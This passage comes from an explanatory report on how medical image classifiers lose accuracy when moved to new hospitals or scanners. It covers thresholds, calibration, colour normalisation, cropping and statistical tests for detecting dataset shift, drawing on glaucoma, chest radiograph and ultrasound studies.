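| Adversarial and balancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
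| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |

Ordinary training produced a network that performed worse than chance when the correlation was reversed. On the radiographs, balancing the data alone, by repeating images from the rare combinations, recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The best disentanglement methods removed much more of the information about sex, but their AUC under the reversed correlation was only 0.01 higher than with balancing, well within the variation between training runs. On the retinal scans, they reached 0.98 and 0.97, compared with 0.90 for balancing, although the balancing result varied widely between runs.

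Distance correlation helped little on the radiographs until Müller and Berens combined it with balancing. The likely reason is the same conflict that affects adversarial training. If sex and diagnosis agree in 95% of the training images, numbers that predict one accurately can't be independent of numbers that predict the other. Balancing removes the correlation first. However, the mutual information method did well without balancing, so the conflict doesn't prevent every method from working. That method took 52 minutes to train on the radiographs, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with balancing.

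Maximum mean discrepancy performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.49 on the reversed radiographs when used without balancing. Müller and Berens suggest that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler problem is that it reaches zero whenever the two pairs have the same distribution, even if one is an exact copy of the other, so a network can satisfy the penalty without separating anything.

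The benchmark fairly tests whether a method can remove one known shortcut, but hospital source is a harder case. Sex and the image filter each have two values, and every training image had correct labels for both. Two hospitals may differ in their machines, processing, patients and labelling all at once. A method that removes the differences between two pooled hospitals has no examples of how a third differs from them.

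The benefits also depended on how strong the correlation was. On the retinal scans, the methods helped little until about 90% of the training images followed the misleading pattern. Müller and Berens add that a network may switch to another shortcut once training has suppressed the first, as DeGrave and colleagues warned about the COVID-19 classifiers.

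## What changes when a classifier moves to a new hospital or scanner

Developers can correct a classifier only with the sources they have, so a hospital outside the training pool still has to test it on local patients. The hospital needs to know how well the classifier ranks those patients by likelihood of disease, whether its operating threshold still works or misses most of the disease, and whether its scores still match the actual probability of disease. Each of these properties can fail while the others hold, and each failure needs a different remedy.

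### Ranking, threshold and calibration

The example of the invented Hospital B showed that a drop in every score can ruin sensitivity without changing the AUC. A second example separates all three properties. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a disease, and that a classifier's log odds are normally distributed within both the diseased and healthy groups, with equal variance. The AUC is 0.90, the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5. Each row of the table describes a new hospital where one thing is different.

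| Change | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | True probability at a score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| All log odds fall by 2 | 0.90 | 42% | 98% | 97% |
| All log odds double | 0.90 | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| Prevalence falls to 5% | 0.90 | 82% | 82% | 17% |
| Random noise enters the log odds | 0.82 | 74% | 74% | 67% |

If all log odds fall by 2, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.12 restores the original sensitivity. Doubling the log odds makes the classifier overconfident but changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. If the disease becomes rarer, the prevalence correction described earlier repairs the scores. Adding noise with as much variance as the log odds already had within each group is the most serious change, because it damages the ranking of cases, which no new threshold or rescaling can repair.

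### How far the ranking falls

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, measured ranking and thresholds across three public collections of retinal photographs: ACRIMA (705 images from Valencia), RIM-ONE DL (485 from three Spanish hospitals) and ORIGA (650). Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A hollow in the disc, called the cup, tends to widen with the disease.

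They fine-tuned five convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0 and InceptionV3) on each of the three collections with three random seeds, for a total of 45 networks. The seed affected both how the images were divided and how training proceeded. They tested each network on a held-out 15% of its own collection and on all of the other two. The table gives the mean AUC.

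| Trained on | ACRIMA test | ORIGA test | RIM-ONE DL test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| ORIGA | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.758 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.932 |

The classifiers' average AUC was 0.913 on the collection they were trained on and 0.702 on the other collections, a fall of 0.211 (95% confidence interval 0.135 to 0.286). AUC fell by at least 0.179 for every architecture, and three seeds were too few to show that any architecture was more robust than the rest.

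The near-perfect result on ACRIMA inflates the average fall. None of the collections includes patient identifiers, so a patient's two eyes may be split between the training and test sets. Without ACRIMA as a training source, the average fall is 0.157, and between ORIGA and RIM-ONE DL alone it is 0.133. The confidence intervals reflect only the randomness of training, and three collections cannot show how much the result would vary across hospitals.

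Two studies of chest radiographs show how strongly the measured drop in AUC depends on the experiment. Both research teams trained separate networks on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, then tested each network on all four. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, used a DenseNet-121 and averaged the AUC over eight findings. Rafferty and Rajan used seven convolutional designs and averaged over six findings. Each cell below gives the AUC from Pooch and colleagues, then the mean for Rafferty and Rajan's seven designs.

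| Trained on | ChestX-ray14 test | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.80 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.67 |
| PadChest | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.83 / 0.94 |

Both studies used the same four collections, but the average AUC fell by 0.06 in the older study (from 0.82 to 0.76) and by 0.25 in the newer one (from 0.88 to 0.63).

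The studies' designs differ in ways that could affect their results. Pooch and colleagues used all the frontal images, including 249,995 from MIMIC-CXR. Rafferty and Rajan kept only radiographs taken with the beam going from back to front, then discarded many images from the common classes, leaving 14,180 to 35,892 per collection. Their PadChest set had 48 cases of pneumothorax, so its test portion had about five, but the average gives pneumothorax the same weight as every other finding.

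The study also used a single random seed for each design. A ResNet50 trained on CheXpert had an AUC of 0.590 on PadChest, while ResNet101, a deeper version of the same network, had 0.880. Such a large gap between such similar networks suggests that chance in training plays a large part. The study is good evidence that severe drops in performance happen, but a weak basis for predicting how much a particular classifier's performance will drop.

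### Classifiers that lose nothing

Some classifiers rank patients as well at a new hospital as at the one that supplied their training data. Pooch and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert that had an AUC of 0.804 on CheXpert and 0.816 on PadChest. Their MIMIC-CXR network had an AUC of 0.828 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.823 on PadChest. A network trained on PadChest reached 0.830 there, so by this measure, the Alicante hospital that supplied PadChest would have gained almost nothing from training its own classifier.

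In 6 of 90 comparisons in the glaucoma study, a network had a higher AUC on another collection than on the test set from the collection it was trained on. All six involved networks trained on ORIGA, whose test set had only about 25 glaucoma images, so some of these differences may reflect an ORIGA score that was low by chance.

The difference between a classifier's score at a new hospital and its score on the original test set depends on the difficulty of the two test sets and the accuracy of their labels, as well as the quality of the classifier. A hospital learns more by testing the imported classifier and a locally trained one on the same patients. If it has too few images to train its own, it can compare several imported classifiers with each other.

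### What happens to the threshold

Rahman and colleagues set each network's threshold to maximize Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) on validation images from its own collection. On their own collections, the networks had an average sensitivity of 0.831 and specificity of 0.870. On the other collections, sensitivity fell to 0.726 and specificity to 0.506, so the networks flagged about half of the healthy eyes.

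Whether the networks mostly raised false alarms or missed cases depended on the pair of training and test collections. Networks trained on ACRIMA called most RIM-ONE DL images glaucoma, with a sensitivity of 0.917 and a specificity of 0.187. But the DenseNet121 trained on ACRIMA missed about half of the glaucoma in ORIGA, with a sensitivity of 0.492 and a specificity of 0.754. A hospital therefore can't assume that a threshold set on another collection will lead to false alarms rather than missed cases.

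Part of this loss comes from arbitrary thresholds rather than dataset shift. Of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA, 13 separated their validation images perfectly, so every threshold in the gap between the two classes worked equally well on those images. Across all 45 networks, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.95. Without ACRIMA as a training source, specificity on the other collections was still only 0.570, so most of the loss remains.

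A decision threshold can fail on new data even when the classifier ranks cases better. The ResNet101 that Rafferty and Rajan trained on CheXpert had a higher AUC on PadChest (0.880) than on CheXpert (0.816), but its specificity fell from 0.564 to 0.100. Across their external tests, sensitivity was usually above 0.9 and specificity usually below 0.4. The edema classifier at Stanford made the opposite error, missing almost every case.

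Commercial systems normally come with a preset threshold. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a program certified for sale in Europe, at its default threshold of 0.50. They used radiographs of 940 adults from hospitals in Istanbul, Izmir, Ankara and Sofia, all of whom also had a CT scan. Radiologists used the CT scans to confirm each finding, then judged whether it was visible on the radiograph. The program had to name the right finding and mark the right place.

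Overall sensitivity ranged from 64% for atelectasis to 91% for fractures, and specificity from 82% for consolidation to 98% for fractures and pneumothorax. These are averages, and results differed between hospitals. For pleural effusion, sensitivity ranged from 69% to 91%, specificity from 81% to 95%, and positive predictive value from 14% to 89%.

Prevalence explains most of that last range. Effusion was present in 4.3% of the patients at one hospital and 32.9% at another. If both hospitals had the overall sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 87%, the positive predictive value would be 22% at the first and 76% at the second. The remaining differences could come from the scanners, the patients or the radiologists, since each hospital's own team decided which findings were visible. Some of the significance tests also look unreliable. Basar and colleagues report p < 0.001 for differences in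 sensitivity to pneumothorax, but there were only 21 cases and the program missed two.

The study does not measure how far performance fell, because it has no result from the developer's own test data to compare with. It also had only yes-or-no outputs, not the underlying scores. Without the scores, nobody can calculate an AUC, check calibration or try another threshold, so a hospital that wants to correct a failing threshold needs its supplier to provide them. Basar and colleagues recommend local validation and continued monitoring, and they cite a systematic review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) as evidence that performance can fall in external tests.

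### Setting a new threshold on local images

A hospital with some labelled images of its own can choose a new threshold without retraining the network. Rahman and colleagues tested this by drawing 10% of the images in the new collection (48 to 70 images) and choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's J on them. They compared the old and new thresholds on the other 90% and averaged the results over 200 random draws.

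| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training collection | 0.726 | 0.506 | 0.616 |
| From 10% of the new collection | 0.609 | 0.670 | 0.639 |

Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, rose by only 0.023, with a confidence interval (−0.014 to 0.061) that includes zero. The new threshold mainly replaced false alarms with missed cases. The gain was largest, but still only 0.052, for networks moved from ACRIMA to RIM-ONE DL, where the old threshold had been worst.

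How well a classifier ranks images limits the accuracy it can reach at any threshold. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a classifier with an AUC of 0.70 cannot have a balanced accuracy above about 0.65. Using 30% of the images instead of 10% raised balanced accuracy only to 0.645, so the new thresholds were already close to optimal for these networks.

Youden's J also gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, which rarely suits screening. Under the same assumptions, if a hospital had to find 90% of cases, a network with the home AUC of 0.913 would flag about a quarter of healthy eyes, and one with an AUC of 0.70 would flag about 70%.

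A hospital also gets only one draw, and its result can differ from the average over 200 draws. Ten percent of RIM-ONE DL is 48 images, about 17 of them with glaucoma. With 17 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. To measure a sensitivity of 0.90 with a standard error of 3 points, a hospital needs about 100 cases. Between 26% and 56% of the images in each of these collections show glaucoma, but Rahman and colleagues put the prevalence in screening at about 3.5%. At that rate, a hospital would need nearly 2,900 labelled patients to get 100 cases, unless it sought out known cases.

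### Correcting overconfidence with temperature scaling

A new threshold changes decisions and leaves the scores alone. Temperature scaling changes the scores. It divides the log odds *z* by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting them to a score:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A temperature *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, a patient whose log odds are 3 gets a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on validation images.

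In *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, Wang (2026) tested the method on networks that classify breast lesions as benign or malignant. The study used four public collections, two network designs (EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer ViT-B/16) and five random seeds. Wang fitted *T* on images from the training collection, then applied it unchanged to the others.

Wang measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of predictions. On the other collections, this expected calibration error fell from 0.180 to 0.150, and the cross-entropy loss fell from 0.848 to 0.682. Many training collections were small, and in a quarter of the external runs the validation set was too small to fit a temperature, so *T* stayed at 1. The averages therefore probably understate the benefit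 where a temperature was fitted.

An error of 0.150 still means that the networks' confidence differed from their accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling can correct the overconfidence a network already had on data like its training collection, but images from that collection contain no information about what changes at the next hospital. If all log odds fall by 2 there, the correction has to add 2 to each of them, and temperature scaling can't do this because it only divides them by *T*.

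Dividing the log odds by a positive number also cannot improve the classifier's decisions. It does not change their sign, so each patient stays on the same side of a threshold of 0.5. The ranking of patients stays the same too. A supplier who reports that a classifier has been calibrated may have improved only how well its scores match probabilities, and only for patients like those in the calibration set.

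### Separating the scanner from the hospital

Hospitals usually differ in both their machines and their patients. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) studied two hospitals in northern Spain that used the same model of Fujifilm X-ray machine. The second hospital also had machines from Carestream and General Electric.

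Researchers trained VGG16, a convolutional network, to detect COVID-19 using 300 Fujifilm radiographs from one hospital. They then tested it on four sets of 94 images, half of them positive. Three radiologists labelled all the images by the same criteria, which reduces the risk of annotation shift.

| Test images | AUC compared with the home test | What is new at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, second hospital | −0.098 | Hospital |
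| Carestream, second hospital | −0.189 | Image processing |
| GE, second hospital | −0.335 | Response function, with different processing |

A detector's response function describes how it turns X-ray exposure into pixel values. When the exposure doubles, a linear detector doubles the pixel value, while a logarithmic one adds a fixed amount to it. The Fujifilm and Carestream machines are logarithmic. The GE machine is linear, and the network did no better than chance on its images.

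The two changes of machine reduced performance more than the change of hospital did, which is evidence that acquisition shift can matter more than differences in patients and local practice. When the team grouped the test images by the network's features, the groups matched the three makes of machine. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals were mixed together, and so were images with and without COVID-19. The result was the same after the team cropped out metal markers at the edges of the images.

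The exact division of the loss is less certain because it comes from one network and each step used different patients. The 94 Carestream images came from only 44 people. The GE machine differs from the others in both its processing and its response function, so the last step does not isolate either one. A simple test would be to take the logarithm of the GE pixel values and rerun the same network. If the AUC recovered, the response function would be the cause, and the hospital could fix it without retraining.

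Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for each model of machine. In one of their experiments, replacing about a third of the Fujifilm training images with GE images lowered the AUC on Fujifilm images by 0.080. However, this also left fewer Fujifilm images for training, and the team did not report whether the classifier trained on both did better on the GE machine. Training separate classifiers would also leave each one with very few examples of rare diseases. The more immediate lesson for a hospital is to test a classifier on each of its machines and on any new one it buys.

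### Adjusting colour and cropping to the lesion

If differences in appearance cause part of the loss, making images look alike should recover some of it. Rahman and colleagues compared five ways of doing this and retrained all their networks for each one. Among these, gray-world balancing equalises the average red, green and blue in a photograph, CLAHE strengthens local contrast up to a limit, and Ben Graham's method subtracts the local average colour to remove uneven lighting.

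LAB reference normalization separates lightness from colour and rescales each channel so that its mean and spread match the averages in the training collection. Strong colour augmentation leaves test images unchanged and randomly varies the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images, so that the network becomes less sensitive to such differences. The sensitivities and specificities below were measured on other collections at the original threshold.

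| Method | AUC, home | AUC, other collections | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.726 | 0.506 |
| Gray-world | 0.920 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.507 |
| CLAHE | 0.915 | 0.712 | 0.689 | 0.559 |
| Ben Graham | 0.910 | 0.733 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| LAB reference | 0.910 | 0.755 | 0.653 | 0.674 |
| Strong colour augmentation | 0.912 | 0.754 | 0.607 | 0.729 |

The two best methods recovered about a quarter of the lost AUC, with almost no loss of performance on the original collection. Unlike a new threshold, they improved how the networks ranked images, and they needed no labels from the new collection. The largest reported gain was for networks moved from RIM-ONE DL to ACRIMA, whose images are a strong orange-red. LAB reference normalization raised their AUC from 0.635 to 0.795. Colour is therefore one cause of the loss, but about three quarters of the loss remained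 after correction. Sensitivity also fell with both methods, so a hospital that adopts either one would need to check its threshold again.

Cropping an image around a lesion removes the surroundings, along with many traces of where the image came from. In the ultrasound study, Wang gave the networks either the whole image or a rectangle around the lesion with a margin of 12%.

| Network and input | AUC, home | AUC, other collections |
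|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, whole image | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| EfficientNet-B0, cropped | 0.859 | 0.735 |
| ViT-B/16, whole image | 0.719 | 0.666 |
| ViT-B/16, cropped | 0.808 | 0.805 |

Cropping raised the external AUC of both networks, and the cropped transformer's average AUC did not fall when it moved to a new collection. The evidence for the second result is weaker. The home average covers only four collections, with a confidence interval from 0.646 to 0.970, and one of the four, BUS-UCLM, has lesion images from at most 38 patients. The external networks also trained on a larger share of their source collection (85% instead of 70%). The gain from cropping is better established because it was measured on the same moves with and without the crop.

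The crops came from outlines supplied with the collections, so the result applies to a clinic where someone has already found the lesion and marked it in a similar way. Buetas Arcas and colleagues used mammogram patches to show how much a classifier's performance can drop when the crops become looser or tighter.

### Pooling the glaucoma collections

Rahman and colleagues also trained networks on two collections together and tested them on the third. The average AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on only one of the two. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.036 to 0.023, which rules out a large benefit from pooling but not a small one. Pooling scored 0.034 higher than the worse single source and 0.048 lower than the better one. A hospital without labels can't tell which source is better, so pooling may be a useful way to avoid relying on the worse one.

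To separate the effect of data variety from that of data quantity, they trained a control on pools cut down to the size of a single collection. The control's AUC was 0.712, a gain of 0.010 that could easily be due to chance.

Differences in prevalence may explain some of the disappointing result. Glaucoma is present in 56% of ACRIMA images, 35% of RIM-ONE DL and 26% of ORIGA. A classifier that used only the source of each image would have an AUC of 0.56 in the pool of ORIGA and RIM-ONE DL, 0.60 in the pool of ACRIMA and RIM-ONE DL, and 0.66 in the pool of ACRIMA and ORIGA. In the size-matched control, the changes in external AUC for these pools were +0.043, +0.031 and −0.043, so the pool in which source best predicted glaucoma had the worst result. Three overlapping pools cannot establish a pattern, but a test with equal prevalence in each source would be easy to run.

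### A collection that no network could learn

A fourth collection, G1020, has 1,020 retinal photographs, 296 of them labelled glaucoma. Every network trained elsewhere performed at chance on it. The 45 AUCs averaged 0.493 and ranged from 0.458 to 0.529. Pooling, colour correction and new thresholds made no difference.

Dataset shift alone probably does not explain the poor results on G1020, because Rahman and colleagues then trained the same five networks on G1020 itself and the average AUC on held-out images was only 0.523. They also used outlines supplied with the collection to measure the height of the cup relative to the disc, a standard sign of glaucoma. This ratio averaged 0.469 in images labelled glaucoma and 0.461 in the others, and had an AUC of 0.526 when used as a classifier.

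The labels may be wrong, or they may rest on information that the optic disc does not show, such as tests of the patient's vision. Rahman and colleagues do not claim that the labels are wrong. The way the team prepared the images may also be at fault. The G1020 crops were looser than those of ACRIMA and RIM-ONE DL, so the disc filled less of the picture, and the team did not train on the uncropped photographs. A poor crop would not easily explain the cup measurements, because those came from the supplied outlines, though 230 images had no usable outline.

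When an imported classifier scores near 0.5 on a hospital's own images, the classifier may have failed, or the local labels may not describe anything visible in the images. Before rejecting the classifier, the hospital can ask a specialist to read a sample of the images without seeing the labels. If the specialist can't reproduce the labels either, the hospital can't conclude much about the classifier from the test.

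## Detecting shift and detecting wrong predictions

A hospital can test a classifier on its own labelled patients before using it, but conditions may change afterwards, for example when a scanner gets new software or a screening programme brings in healthier patients. Reliable labels take time to obtain, so researchers have developed checks that need only the images and the classifier's scores. Some detect whether recent images differ from earlier ones, some identify the kind of change, and others estimate which predictions are wrong. A method that works for one task may be useless for another.

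### Comparing two batches of images

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent images with a reference batch, usually images the developer used to validate the classifier. It measures how different the batches are and how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. A radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 brightness values, too many to compare directly using a few hundred images, so the tester first reduces each image to a short list of numbers.

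The classifier's scores can serve as that list. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients below each possible score in the two batches and finds the largest gap. At the invented Hospital A, nobody scored below 0.1, while at Hospital B 605 of 1,000 patients did, a gap of 0.605. Two batches of 1,000 from the same distribution would have a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. For two batches of 50, that threshold is about 0.27.

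The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. A classifier for 14 findings needs 14 tests, and each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% by raising an alarm only when at least one test has a p-value below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

Maximum mean discrepancy, which Müller and Berens used as a training penalty, can compare many features at once. The tester gives every pair of images a similarity of e^(−*d*²/σ), where *d* is the distance between their features and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared discrepancy is

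average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.18. To find the p-value, the tester shuffles the images between the two batches and recalculates the result, perhaps 999 times. If 12 of the shuffled results are 0.18 or higher, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 999), or 0.013.

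A third approach is to train a new classifier on half of each batch to tell the batches apart, then test it on the other half. If the batches come from the same distribution, its expected accuracy is 50%. To reject chance at the 5% level, it must get at least 61 of 100 test images right, or at least 532 of 1,000. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would reach the first threshold about 13% of the time and the second about 88%.

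### Choosing a batch size and an alarm rate

Larger batches reveal smaller changes but take longer to collect. A hospital that takes 50 radiographs a day needs ten days to collect 500 and twenty to collect 1,000, and the classifier may be making more errors all that time.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in research, but a hospital that ran one such test a week would expect two or three false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one every 19 years, but the test would miss more real changes. Each exam in one mammography collection has four related images, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole exams when they calculated p-values. Shuffling the images separately would have made false alarms more common.

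### Results on digits and retinal photographs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table shows the share of shifts each test detected at the 5% significance level for different numbers of new images.

| Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
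|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on classifier outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Mean discrepancy on features of an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Mean discrepancy on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Batch classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The output test did best on average and required no extra network, but the averages cover shifts of very different sizes. With 1,000 images, the output test detected 97% of the strongest combined rotations, movements and zooms, but only 10% of the cases with slight noise. It detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one image in ten.

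Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ran a more realistic comparison in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, using 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes), then changed the mix of patients or images in the new batch.

The batch classifier did best here. After training on 1,000 images, it detected a shift towards lower-quality photographs 81% of the time with 100 test images and every time with 500. A mean-discrepancy test with trained features detected the same shift 42% of the time with 500 images. That test used smaller versions of the photographs, but the batch classifier detected the shift 98% of the time when Koch and colleagues gave it images of that size.

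The two studies rank the methods differently partly because a batch classifier needs enough images to learn from. Once it has them, it can pick up differences that hardly affect the disease scores. Its main disadvantage is that every comparison requires training a new classifier.

### What a source-prediction test can establish

If the two batches come from different hospitals, the batch classifier is a source-prediction test like that of Zech and colleagues, and its success shows only that the images contain information about their source. A tester can also freeze a disease classifier and train a new head to predict the source from its features. If the new head succeeds, the features contain source information, but the disease score may not depend on it.

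For example, suppose a disease score is the sum of two features. The first feature is three units higher in images from Hospital B than in images from Hospital A, and the second is three units lower. Either feature would help to identify the hospital, but the two differences cancel in the disease score.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built the same situation in two real networks, DenseNet-121 models trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Each computes 1,024 features and has 18 outputs, so its features can change in many ways without changing any output. They moved the features of 2,000 chest radiographs in such a direction, by three amounts in each network. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A test on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on the outputs raised none. This shows that a network can contain detectable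 information without using it, but not how often real networks ignore source information.

A source-prediction test can also succeed because the disease is more common at one source than another. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. At those rates, a program that detected pneumonia perfectly and used no other information could identify the source of 66.5% of images in an equal mixture. Testing only images with the same label removes this clue, provided that both hospitals assign labels in the same way.

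If the test detects nothing, that is only weak evidence that source information is absent, because the classifier may have had too little training data. The batch classifier of Koch and colleagues detected a shift to female patients 79% of the time when trained on 30,000 images, but no more often than the false-alarm rate when trained on 1,000.

A tester has to look at a classifier's disease predictions to find out whether it uses the source. DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between images and measured the change in the score, while Compton and colleagues compared errors across groups of patients.

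### Identifying the kind of shift

A hospital that detects a shift needs to know whether to correct the scores for a new prevalence or to look for a change in the images. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method that separates these cases without labels for the new images. It first runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the disease classifier's outputs and a mean-discrepancy test on image features. If either test detects a shift after correction for multiple testing, the method estimates the new prevalence from the outputs.

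The method then draws an adjusted reference batch with that prevalence. Suppose the original reference batch has 2,000 images, 200 with pneumonia, and the estimated prevalence in the new batch is 30%. Keeping the 200 pneumonia images and 467 of the others gives the right proportion. The method then repeats both tests against the adjusted batch.

| Features after adjustment | Outputs | Conclusion |
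|---|---|---|
| Match | – | Prevalence shift |
| Still differ | Differed before adjustment, match after it | Prevalence shift and a change in the images |
| Still differ | Any other result | A change in the images only |

The two tests complement each other. The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence, but it detected only 25% of scanner changes in 250 mammography exams. Tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The best features came from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. One such network, trained only on everyday photographs, worked well on medical images. A network trained to detect one disease may discard image details that would reveal a new scanner.

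Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest radiographs from PadChest and a relabelled part of the NIH collection, on American mammograms from six scanners, and on retinal photographs from three collections. They repeated each simulated shift 200 times.

| Simulated shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
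| Prevalence with a change in scanner, source or patients' sex | 1,000 | 85% |

Accuracy on combined acquisition and prevalence shifts was 100% on the retinal photographs but only 77% on PadChest. The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both change the image features. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records of the equipment and of patients' age and sex.

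The prevalence estimate is another weak point because it assumes that the disease still looks the same to the classifier. In the earlier example, a scanner that doubled the false-alarm rate raised the estimated prevalence from 1.2% to nearly 14%. Adjusting the reference batch to 14% prevalence makes the share of positive calls match again, but the image features still differ. The method could then report a prevalence shift as well as a change in the images, although only the scanner had changed. The reported accuracies are therefore most relevant to changes like those simulated, none of which affected how people label the images.

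### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

An alarm does not show that performance has fallen. In their retinal study, Koch and colleagues also measured how well the disease classifier detected retinopathy that needed referral to a specialist.

| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent quality | 67% | 99% |
| Adequate quality | 66% | 97% |
| Men | 66% | 98% |
| Women | 66% | 98% |
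| No other condition recorded | 58% | 98% |
| Another condition, such as cataract | 82% | 96% |
| White patients | 54% | 99% |
| Indian patients | 79% | 96% |

The shift to adequate-quality images was easy to detect, but it changed sensitivity by only one percentage point and specificity by two. Accuracy fell further, from 96% to 92%, partly because referable disease was more common in those images (roughly 16% against 9%, calculated from the rates). The shift to female patients was very hard to detect and would have done no harm. A change in ethnic mix could matter more, since the classifier missed 46% of cases among White patients and 21% among Indian patients. Some of that difference may come from the threshold, because specificity was higher among White patients.

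Badea and colleagues compared alarms with performance more systematically by altering radiographs in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and lower contrast, and running both networks on the altered images. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. They also tried to predict how much each change would worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0).

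The shift in average probability predicted this change with a typical error of 0.0068. A guess based on the average change in other kinds of alteration had a typical error of 0.0148, and the feature measures did not reliably beat it. For losses in AUC, however, a feature measure predicted best, and the shift in average probability did worse than the guess. A hospital therefore can't treat an alarm from either test as a general measure of lost performance.

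This evidence is limited because the alterations were artificial and both networks had an AUC below the team's minimum of 0.75. In two other networks, which passed a separate minimum of 0.70, features could also change without affecting the outputs. Conversely, when the team slightly changed these networks' features to add 0.5 or 1 to all the log odds, the Brier score worsened and the output test raised an alarm, but the feature test did not.

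Performance can also fall when the images do not change. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with clear disease and 100 borderline cases. The classifier flags all the clear cases and 20 of the borderline ones. If only clear cases count as disease, its sensitivity is 100%. If a new guideline counts borderline cases too, its sensitivity falls to 120/200, or 60%. The images and scores are the same, so no test that uses only images and scores can detect this annotation shift, however large the batch. To detect it, the hospital has to compare recent predictions with recent labels.

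### Estimating performance without labels

Some methods try to estimate performance from a classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier flags 100 patients with an average score of 0.60 and gives the other 900 an average score of 0.02. If the scores are calibrated, it correctly flags about 60 patients and misses about 18 cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 60/78, or 77%.

The calculation is wrong if the classifier is poorly calibrated. If 6% of the unflagged patients have the disease instead of 2%, the classifier misses 54 cases and its sensitivity is 53%, but this cannot be detected from the scores. An estimate of overall accuracy based on average confidence can be wrong by as much as the expected calibration error. Wang's ultrasound networks still had an expected calibration error of 15 percentage points on other collections after temperature scaling.

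Newer methods also use disagreement between models or train a second model to predict errors. Flühmann and colleagues, cited by Badea and colleagues, estimated the numbers of correct and wrong calls on chest radiographs without using labels, but also found shifts under which the estimates fail. Badea and colleagues' own error-predicting models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images, too little for a fair test of the approach.

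*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-Ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi et al., 2026) groups radiographs by how much of their detail is coarse or fine and reports that errors concentrate in certain groups. This could help a hospital decide which images to review first.

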